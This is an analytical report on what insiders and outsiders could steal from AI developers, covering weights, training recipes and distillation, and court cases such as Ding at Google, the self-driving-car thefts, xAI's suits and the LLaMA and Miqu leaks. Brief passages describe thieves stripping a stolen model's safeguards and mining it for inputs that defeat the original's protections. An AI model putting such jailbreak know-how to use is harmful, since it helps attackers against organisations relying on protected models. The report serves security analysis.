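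Newer models that had probably seen the published paper did better but still fell short of its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. A written description was not enough for an AI agent to get the method's full benefit. If people have similar trouble, working code is worth more than a written description of the same method, and an engineer who has made it work before may be worth even more. Experiment logs would also be worth more, because they could help a recipient avoid the same failures.

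Small-scale improvements are easier to find. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated search that proposed, ran and refined its own experiments. After ten rounds, it had cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Under the formula, that improvement would be worth about seven months, but a recipient who can run the same search has no reason to buy or steal it. The search only had to beat a standard starting point, while the agents in Owen and Bye's test had to match a particular human invention.

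The faster research moves, the sooner any secret loses its value. METR estimates that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). If efficiency is also improving twice as fast, a method once worth four months of progress is now worth two.

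### What weights and outputs give away

A thief who takes the weights also gets part of the recipe. The arrangement of the numbers in the file shows how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect, so an expert can reconstruct most of the architecture. A series of checkpoints would also show how the weights changed during training.

A file of final weights does not contain the training data, the rules used to select that data, or a record of the experiments that failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. Developers can evidently publish their weights while keeping their data recipes private.

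An outsider can obtain some of a model's ability without its weights or recipe through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a developer might send the stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case from 2019, which kept 97% of the original model's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

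A model trained by distillation learns mainly what the copier's questions cover, and the copier still needs a decent base model and enough compute. The teacher model's outputs also reveal little about how its developer trained it, so the copier has to collect new outputs when a stronger version comes out. Even so, distillation makes stolen weights less valuable to a developer who can buy access to the model, since an ordinary account provides much of what they want.

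Stolen weights make distillation easier. A lab can limit or ban a customer who asks its model millions of systematic questions, but it cannot see what a thief does with a private copy. The copy also gives the probability of every possible next token, which is more informative for training than the answer alone.

### A rival frontier lab

A rival lab can make the fullest use of a recipe because it has the compute to benefit from methods that work only at scale and engineers who can adapt them to its systems. A 30% saving might gain it only a few months, but those months matter to a company competing to have the best model, and the saving applies to its largest runs. Logs of failed experiments would also be useful to a lab about to try the same things.

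Weights are worth less to a rival lab because it already has models of similar ability. The rival could study the stolen model, compare its own models with it, or use it to generate training data. Selling the stolen model as its own would make more money but be much riskier.

The owner of the weights could question the rival's public model and look for its own model's unusual phrases, mistakes and gaps in knowledge. It could also train its models in advance to give a distinctive answer to a secret question. The rival could weaken these signs with further training. Similar answers would not prove theft, because distillation or training on web pages that quote the original model can also produce them.

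The rival's own staff are probably the greater risk to it. To run a public service, the rival needs engineers to install and maintain the model, and some of them would notice that the company had no data, logs or checkpoints from the run that supposedly produced it. Staff move between labs and can tell others what they saw. If a court ordered an inspection, comparing the parameters could show whether the weights were copied, since two separate training runs do not produce the same numbers.

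A small group at a rival lab could use the stolen weights internally for a long time without anyone outside finding out. The rival could then distil the stolen model into one of its own, which would contain none of the copied parameters. By then, the original lab might have released a better model.

### A start-up with little compute

A start-up can rent enough machines to run a large model, but if it sold access to stolen weights, it would face the same risk of exposure as a frontier lab and have less money to survive a lawsuit. It can legally buy access to the same model, or build on an open-weight model that is a few months behind. The weights of a small specialised model might tempt it more, because the model is cheap to run and easier to hide inside a product.

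Among the insights, a startup would gain least from methods for very large pretraining runs. It could apply a post-training recipe or a way of making synthetic data to an open-weight model within weeks. Methods for running models cheaply would lower its largest regular cost. A departing engineer who founds a company is likely to know which of these it needs, and may remember enough to do without the files.

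### A state

A state can use stolen weights in secret because it does not need to sell anything. An intelligence agency could run the model on its own network, remove the safeguards and use it for hacking or analysis. The developer could not see the agency's requests or cut off its access. This matters most to a government that the developer has blocked from using the model. The state could also search its copy for inputs that defeat the original's safeguards, then use them against organisations that rely on the model.

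A state can wait longer than a company to benefit from a recipe, and it can pass the recipe to several domestic labs at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could help a country make up for inferior hardware, but the evidence on scale suggests that this benefit is limited. A country short of advanced chips needs efficient methods most, yet it may not have enough compute to get the full advantage of the best ones. It would gain more from insights that work at any scale, such as better data selection, and from designs that help it build larger clusters from weaker chips.

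### A criminal group

Criminals want a capability they can use now, so weights are the more attractive asset to them. With a private copy, a criminal group avoids the monitoring and risk of a ban that come with a customer account, and it can train away the model's safeguards. The group would have to rent or steal time on suitable machines, but it would not need researchers.

Criminals can already do a lot with free models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Stolen weights help them only where the stolen model can do something the free one can't. In hacking, a lead of a few months may still be valuable, because defenders will not yet have fixed the weaknesses that only the newest models can find.

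A criminal group that does not train models cannot use a training recipe directly, but it could sell the recipe to a company or government that does train them, or threaten to publish it unless the lab pays. The recipe's value to the group is then whatever the lab or a buyer would pay.

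## What engineers took from technology companies, and how far those cases apply

A well-informed thief would probably choose the assets worth most to a recipient, while court cases show what some engineers actually took. The best-documented cases involve engineers from teams that built data centres or self-driving cars. The closest precedent for an AI lab is the case of Linwei Ding, who copied documents about the computers on which Google trains its AI models.

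### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, after he had worked at two chip-design companies. He developed software for Google's AI data centres, some of which helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models it supported.

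Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets he took into seven categories, which cover three parts of a data centre:

- Chips and machines: specifications for the main components of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and designs for the machines and larger systems that hold TPUs and GPUs.
- Cluster software: design documents for the software that lets thousands of chips communicate and divides work among them.
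- Network: specifications for a chip component in Google's custom network card, and design documents for the card's software.

All of this is infrastructure design. None of the categories covers model weights, training data or training recipes, and the software categories consist of design documents, not source code.

The known total grew during the investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, which announced the arrest in March 2024, cited more than 500 files. A year later, prosecutors cited more than 1,000. By 2026 they counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. They argued that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets. Those 105 documents had 2,425 pages, about a sixth of the total, according to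 The Wire China, a business magazine that covered the trial.

Ding opened confidential pages on Google's internal website, copied text or screenshots into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google cloud account. Google had data-loss prevention software, which detects or blocks the copying of sensitive files to unapproved places. But a member of its security team testified that copying and pasting removed the details this software relied on, such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. There was also a lot of activity to sift through, since the software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day.

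Ding uploaded the first 129 files to his account on May 21, 2022. He had been talking to a Chinese recruiter since 2020, and that May he had a call with the chairman of Rongshu, a small Beijing technology company looking for a chief technology officer. Rongshu offered him the job in June. Within three months of the first upload, he had copied nearly 600 documents, and he continued until the following spring.

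In 2023 Ding left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He planned to sell software that would combine thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also alleged that in a product video for MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, he explained technology that Google had built.

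In November 2023 he presented Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. On one slide he described himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. On another he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" the platform he had worked on at Google and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him six days later. Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google information he held. The investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads.

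Ding took that call in China. He had left his badge with an intern, who scanned it at the office so that he would appear to be at work. The U.S. Department of Justice says Google had a system for detecting when an employee's badge and network connection were in different places, but the system did not flag Ding.

Ding resigned on December 26, 2023. Around December 29, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google's investigators searched his activity logs only after that, and found the uploads 19 months after the first and almost eight months after the last of the main batch. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and the FBI searched his house the day before.

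Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually blatant because he advertised Google's technology while looking for investors. An engineer who took the same files but did not advertise them might have left the country before being stopped.

### Verdict, sentence and sanctions

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

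In August the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He had told prosecutors at a hearing that they never linked the uploads, which ended in spring 2023, to the plans Ding made that autumn to work with Chinese state bodies (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). He concluded in his ruling that by late 2023 Ding merely wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

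On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that in October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment partnerships. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

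### Could he have built anything?

Prosecutors did not have to prove that Ding could build a working supercomputer, but both sides called experts on the question. The government's experts thought the documents would let him, in the words of a prosecutor's closing argument, "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to develop. Steve Novak, a defence expert, reviewed the 105 documents and thought it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate any part of the system.

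In its opening statement, the defence compared the material to a single piece of a puzzle. It argued that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on AI infrastructure, and that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

These views can both be true, because a design document can save a strong team years of trying alternatives and still be far from enough to build the system. Ding lacked such a team, with only two full-time employees and a part-timer who helped with finances and marketing. MiraclePlus normally invests $300,000 in each start-up, while 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs would have cost about $250 million, at a typical price of roughly $25,000 each. To copy Google's TPUs or network cards, he would also have needed chip engineers and a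 manufacturer.

The documents on GPU clusters were probably the most useful to Zhisuan, because it could buy or rent GPUs, but even these described software written for Google's custom machines. One company that interviewed Ding had raised this concern with his recruiter, saying that Google had developed most of its infrastructure itself and that its employees might not adapt well elsewhere. GPU software was also close to Ding's daily work, so he presumably remembered much of what was in those documents. The TPU and network-card specifications may have contained more that was new to him, but he had little means of using them.

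A large cloud company with its own chip designers could have gained much more from the same files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. He did download them to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The case is therefore good evidence of what a departing engineer may choose to take, but not of how much a recipient would gain.

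### Two self-driving-car cases

Anthony Levandowski was a senior engineer on Google's self-driving-car project, which later became Waymo. He resigned without notice in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving-truck company that Uber bought the same year. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files, about 9.7 gigabytes, from a design server in December 2015. The files included designs for lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect objects around it. Waymo said he had connected a memory-card reader to his work laptop and later erased the laptop.

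Waymo traced the downloads after a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's design. The companies settled in 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets, but in 2019 it disclosed that an independent expert had made adverse findings about some functions of its self-driving software.

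Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document, a weekly report on the project's progress, and admitted opening it after he left. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The report listed the team's goals, measurements and technical problems, including some already solved. It was closer to an AI lab's experiment logs than to a design, and a competitor would have learned from it which difficulties to expect.

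The charges against Weibao Wang in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) are allegations. Wang worked on Apple's self-driving-car project from 2016 to 2018, on a team that developed ways to label real-world objects faster. He had broad access to the project's databases. About 2,700 Apple employees could open at least one of them.

In November 2017, Wang accepted a job at the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was also developing self-driving cars. He gave notice more than four months later, without saying where he was going. Apple reviewed its access logs in May 2018, after he had left, and saw that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days. Agents searched his home in June and found the project's entire source code on his personal devices, and he flew to China that night.

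The timing of the alleged source-code theft is unclear. Prosecutors dated it to August 2016, five months after Wang joined, but described the code on his devices as the version from around the time he left. They dated the other alleged thefts, of files on motion planning, object tracking and hardware, to April 2018. Most of these files were last opened after he left Apple, while he worked for the other company. This suggests he consulted them, though his new employer may not have used them.

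| | Ding, Google | Levandowski, Waymo | Wang, Apple (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Chip, network and cluster-software documents | Sensor designs and other project files | Source code, software designs and hardware descriptions |
| Volume | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | More than 14,000 files, about 9.7 GB | The entire source code and other project files |
| Channel | Notes application, PDFs, personal cloud account | Work laptop and memory card | Personal computer and external drive |
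| Timing | From 19 months to almost 8 months before notice | About six weeks before he left | Mostly in his last days; source code possibly earlier |
| Detection | Tip from outside about a public presentation | A supplier's misdirected email | Review of access logs after he left |
| Evidence of use | No evidence of sharing or of opening the uploads; downloaded before he resigned | Opened one report after leaving; adverse expert findings about Uber's software | Opened most of the files while at the new company |

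Engineers can start copying files long before they give notice. Ding had finished most of his uploads before Google had any reason to think he would leave. A check that started only when an engineer resigned could have found his copying, or Levandowski's, only by searching old logs, though it might have caught some of Wang's as it happened.

None of the three companies stopped the main copying while it was happening. Luck played a large part in exposing Ding and Levandowski, since Google depended on a stranger's tip and Waymo on a supplier's mistake.

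### The argument from precedent

These cases offer a way to predict what departing engineers will take from AI labs. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI labs employ similar people.
2. Those people have similar motives to take material.
3. They can use similar channels.
4. The labs hold similar assets.
5. The known cases are typical of all thefts, including those nobody has discovered.

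If all five are true, departing engineers will mostly take documents and code rather than weights. That would not be enough reason for a lab to protect documents and code first, because one theft of an extremely valuable asset can do more damage than many thefts of ordinary ones. The argument covers only how often engineers will take each asset, and a lab also needs to know how much damage each theft would do.

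### People and motives

The engineers in these cases are similar in many respects to those at AI labs. Every frontier lab needs engineers who can make thousands of chips work together, as Ding did, and Google is itself a frontier developer. But none of the three men worked mainly on training recipes for language models, and the researchers who do may have less reason to copy files.

Ding seems to have wanted documents partly because his own experience was not enough. His recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies over about a year, with little success, and one of them thought he had too little experience in GPU research and development. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that a prosecutor told the jury Ding had "wanted more from himself than what his knowledge and experience could get him". By contrast, a researcher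 who helped invent a lab's best training method can get a well-paid job elsewhere without bringing any files.

Expertise may reduce the need for files, but an expert still can't remember thousands of drawings, settings and test results. Levandowski took files even though he was already one of the best-known engineers in his field.

All three men had or wanted work at a start-up or rival in the same industry. Departing AI engineers often have the same plans, so it is reasonable to assume that most have similar motives. Those motives also affect which assets they want. Ding was trying to sell software for managing AI chips, so a copy of a language model would have done little for his business.

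These cases are much less useful for predicting what an engineer working for an intelligence agency would take. The judge found no such arrangement in Ding's case, and neither Levandowski's case nor the charges against Wang involved one.

### Channels

Ding's method would work at any company where staff can paste text into a notes application and reach a personal account from a work laptop. It suits training recipes especially well, because a 20-page recipe would be about 0.1% of the 14,000 pages he took. Engineers could also take code on a memory card or an external drive, the devices used in the other two cases.

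The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits take up about 2 TB, roughly 200 times Levandowski's 9.7 GB, and would not fit on most staff laptops. It is unclear from the three cases whether an engineer at a well-run lab could access weights this large and move them off the servers.

Small models are similar in size to the files taken in earlier cases. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB, about 40% more than Levandowski's files, and rounding the weights to 8 bits would make them smaller than his files. An engineer could take a small specialised model in much the same way as a folder of designs, so a lab that expects people to steal documents should assume they could steal small models too.

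### Assets

Frontier labs own infrastructure designs, source code and progress reports much like those in the three cases. They also own language model weights, a finished product that someone who has copied it can run on suitable rented machines. The teams in the three cases had nothing comparable. Apple's source code could not drive a car without the right sensors, computers and vehicle, and Google's chip specifications were of little use without a chip manufacturer.

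Ding's case does not show that he could have taken model weights and chose documents instead. Google had large language models while he was copying documents, and he was authorised to see confidential information about AI models, but prosecutors did not suggest that he could open the weights. He would also have had little use for them at Zhisuan.

Engineers may simply take what they can reach. According to the defence, more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding copied, but the U.S. Department of Justice said Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work related to them. Either way, Ding could read them from his laptop. If weights are missing from the known cases mainly because few engineers could open them, a lab that gives hundreds of researchers direct access to its weights should not assume that its own staff won't take them.

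There are also too few cases to settle the matter. Suppose that weights account for a share *p* of all thefts by departing engineers. The chance that *n* cases chosen at random include no theft of weights is then:

chance of no weights = (1 − p)^n

If weights accounted for 63% of thefts, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the three cases involved them. By the usual statistical standard, an explanation is rejected only when this chance falls below 5%, so the three cases cannot rule out that most thefts involve weights. The true uncertainty is greater, because only Ding's employer had a large language model to steal at the time, and one case cannot rule out any share below 95%. Even 30 suitable cases without a theft of weights would leave room for a share of almost 10%.

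That doesn't make a high share likely. Career motives and the difficulty of moving large files are good reasons to expect engineers to take documents and code more often than weights. The three cases add only a little support for that expectation.

### The thefts nobody sees

The calculation also assumes that the known cases are a random sample, which they are not, because copying files leaves evidence. Google could reconstruct uploads from 19 months earlier because its systems had recorded them, and Apple found Wang through its access logs. An engineer who memorises a training recipe and explains it to a new employer creates no such record.

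Ding drew this distinction himself in August 2022, when Rongshu's chairman asked whether he could tell the company's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that confidentiality rules covered the documents but not knowledge once a person had left the job, according to messages published by The Wire China. He may have been wrong about the law, but Google would have had no uploads to find if he had taken only what he remembered.

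If companies detect copied files more often than the use of remembered secrets, known cases will overstate the share that involve files. Suppose, for example, that 100 engineers leave with valuable secrets, 50 in copied files and 50 only in memory. If companies detect 20% of the copying but only 2% of the use of remembered secrets, they will discover ten engineers who copied files and one who relied on memory. Files would then feature in 91% of known cases but only half of all cases. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so nobody can calculate the true share from the known cases.

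Publicity and prosecutors' priorities also skew which cases become known. Ding advertised his plans on a stage. His case also involved an important technology, a famous company and China, and US officials had made Chinese economic espionage a priority for years. A company that discovers a smaller theft by someone joining a domestic rival may prefer a private settlement to a public trial. Cases that reach court also tend to centre on specific documents rather than general know-how, because prosecutors can show documents to a jury. Prosecutors built their case against Ding on 105 of his 1,255 documents, and Levandowski's conviction rested on one document.

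For weights, the bias could go either way. If departing engineers often took weights, companies that watch for large transfers would probably have caught some of those engineers. But a company that had lost its most valuable model might try hard to hide the loss. A state that received the weights would also have no reason to publicize them, whereas Ding exposed himself because he needed investors.

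## What has been taken from AI developers so far

Ding was convicted at trial, and Levandowski pleaded guilty. The cases at companies that build language models are newer, and most of the public detail about them comes from one side. They are still a more direct guide to what an AI lab might lose, because these companies hold the assets that labs worry about.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about Grok to take with him to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

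xAI's account of the timing is precise. It alleged that by late July 2025 Li had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. On July 25, it said, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system, and three days later he resigned. xAI also accused him of deleting logs and renaming files to hide what he had done. It described the files in general terms, as covering AI technology with better features than ChatGPT's.

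xAI alleges that Li admitted at a meeting on August 14 that he had taken files and covered his tracks, and that the company later found more of its material on his devices. Such an admission would be much stronger evidence than a download log, which can record ordinary work. But the public knows of it through xAI's lawsuit, and Bloomberg Law was still reporting it as an allegation in June 2026.

In early September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its files. Judges issue such orders quickly to prevent harm while a case continues, and hers was not a finding that Li stole anything.

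If xAI's account is accurate, Li already had the new job when he copied the files, so he did not need them to get hired. His case would be a second example, after Levandowski's, of an engineer with excellent prospects who copied files anyway. He may have wanted to save time in his new job, or to keep a record of his own work.

Li allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned, so a check that began with his resignation would have been too late to stop him, as it would have been with Ding. But xAI was questioning Li less than three weeks after the alleged copying, whereas Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads.

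### xAI's suit against OpenAI

A month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI's employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. xAI alleged that Li and a second engineer had taken source code, and that a former finance executive had brought OpenAI valuable knowledge of how xAI builds data centres so quickly.

These accusations involve different kinds of evidence. xAI alleged that the second engineer had sent code to his own devices over a wireless connection, which can leave traces on both machines. The finance executive could have taken knowledge of data-centre construction to OpenAI without copying a file. To prove that OpenAI benefited, xAI would have to separate what the executive learned at xAI from what an experienced person in that job would know anyway.

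Judge Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026. *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. Several people can leave for the same rival because it offers better pay or more interesting work. Even if some of them took files, that would not show that OpenAI asked for the files or used them.

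The judge gave xAI a chance to amend its complaint. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims but did not get the extra time. In March it filed a new version with more detail about how OpenAI had recruited Li. OpenAI's recruiters had asked him about past projects and tried to work out where in the company he would fit best. xAI argued that this amounted to encouraging him to steal.

Lin dismissed the suit again on June 15, this time without permission to amend. She considered the questions a routine part of hiring. If they were enough for a lawsuit, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

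Neither ruling settles whether Li or anyone else took xAI's code. When deciding whether to dismiss a case this early, a judge generally assumes the factual claims are true and considers whether they would amount to a legal wrong. xAI therefore lost because of what it failed to allege about OpenAI, before anyone had tested the evidence about xAI's former employees.

Lin's reasoning about interviews matters most for tacit knowledge. An engineer who answers honestly when asked about a past project may reveal which approach worked and which the team abandoned. Under that reasoning, asking the question is not by itself evidence that the rival did anything wrong, so a lab that loses secrets this way will find it hard to bring a case against the rival.

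OpenAI is also accused of receiving hardware designs, in a suit Apple brought in 2026. The same year, Reuters reported an accusation that an employee who left OpenAI for Apple had taken files on an unreleased device. As AI labs start to make consumer hardware, they also compete for hardware engineers, whose files may resemble the sensor drawings in the Waymo case more than a training recipe.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

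Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where the company's executives met. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, before Vince Chhabria, the judge who sentenced Ding.

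OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television on September 30, 2026. It was concealed with toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that someone had installed it around September 28.

Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television on October 5. Investigators also allege that he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and their calendars, and that he left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder elsewhere in the building. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

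OpenAI dismissed him. It said in a statement that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

The meetings would still have been useful to a competitor. Prosecutors say people in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. A listener could learn which projects the company considered promising, and perhaps how some of them worked. This case fits RAND's view that surveillance of conversations threatens algorithmic insights much more than weights.

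### The later allegations against Alfozan

In late November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, in folders arranged by date, according to an article on the Hindi news site Jagran (2026) based on New York Times reporting. Fifteen folders covered September 8 to 28, and on 12 of those days the recordings included meetings in the executive conference room. At least one meeting involved representatives of a foreign government. Others included conversations between OpenAI and its lawyers, which the company considers legally privileged.

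If these dates are right, the recording began almost three weeks before the date when OpenAI concluded the device behind the television was installed. Most of the files must then have come from another recorder, or from the same one on earlier visits.

Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Transcripts are far easier to search and send than recordings, since an hour of speech becomes a text file about as small as a training recipe.

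Prosecutors further allege that on October 5 Alfozan photographed every page of a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company. They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. OpenAI made its statement about weights, source code and customer data in October, before these allegations became public.

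Prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to help build the recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the requests, which covered continuous recording, recording triggered by speech, live listening and encryption of the memory card. A skilled engineer could have built such a device without AI, but staff with no experience of electronics can get the same help.

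### Alfozan's alleged Saudi ties

Prosecutors have pointed to Alfozan's contacts with the Saudi government, mainly to argue that he might flee. They say he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. On October 6 a member of the royal family invited him to join Echelon, an AI company in Riyadh, and he suggested he might move there after an initial public offering, according to Jagran. He had a 16-minute WhatsApp call with a Saudi official the night before his arrest.

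He had also planned to fly one-way to Riyadh with his wife and son on October 12. Prosecutors say the Saudi government booked the flights. His wife and son left without him after the arrest.

None of this establishes that he recorded the meetings for Saudi Arabia. In an October filing, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They have not charged him with espionage or trade secret theft, and in November they were still investigating whether he had shared the recordings with anyone.

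Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote in a motion for his client's release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over, and that many of the recordings involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

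The two positions may be compatible, because a recording can contain a trade secret even if prosecutors cannot yet prove that the person who made it meant to steal one. Prosecutors also have to prove much less for the charge he faces, since secretly recording a private conversation can be a crime whether or not anyone says anything valuable.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail in October. One of his concerns was a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles that offered to pay the entire bond, whatever the amount. On November 24 he approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan is to pay half, and three longtime friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

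"There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and it scheduled a hearing for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he is complying with the conditions and is not a flight risk.

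Alfozan still worked at OpenAI when he allegedly made the recordings, so his case doesn't show what departing engineers take. The tickets and the offer from Echelon could mean that he was about to leave, but prosecutors cited them as signs that he might flee, and he has not said publicly what he planned. At most, the case suggests what an insider might want. If the allegations are true, he went to considerable trouble to obtain conversations and a business document, and did so without having permission to read any restricted file.

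### LLaMA

Two well-known sets of weights have reached the public without their developer's consent. The first was from LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced in February 2023, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta published a paper about the models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially.

About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the weights. People who download a file by torrent can also pass pieces of it on to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down, though it could ask websites to remove copies. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's public page for the LLaMA code.

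The user's identity has never become public. The files were the ones Meta was sending to approved researchers, so the simplest explanation is that one of those researchers posted them or passed them to someone who did. A Meta employee could also have posted them, but an outsider with approved access had everything needed to do it. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process and defended its decision to share the models with researchers.

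At 16 bits per parameter, the four models together take up about 236 GB, roughly 24 times the size of the files that Waymo accused Levandowski of taking. Sending that much data at 100 megabits per second would still take only a little over five hours, and many people downloaded the full set.

The LLaMA leak also shows how quickly outsiders can use weights. Within about two weeks, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on an ordinary laptop, without needing Meta's training data or experiment logs. Meta had already published the code for running the models, which made this easier. A thief who took a closed lab's weights might have to write some of that code first.

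### Miqu

The second leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. In late January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral sold only through its own service.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection within days. He said an employee of one of the company's early-access customers had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. According to Mensch, the copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify where a copy came from. He took the leak lightly and suggested that the account holder consider crediting Mistral.

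According to Mensch, the person responsible worked for a customer, and Mistral itself had handed over the copy. Both points are only partly known in the LLaMA case. The public evidence is the company's own word, though Mistral had little to gain by inventing a story about losing control of a model.

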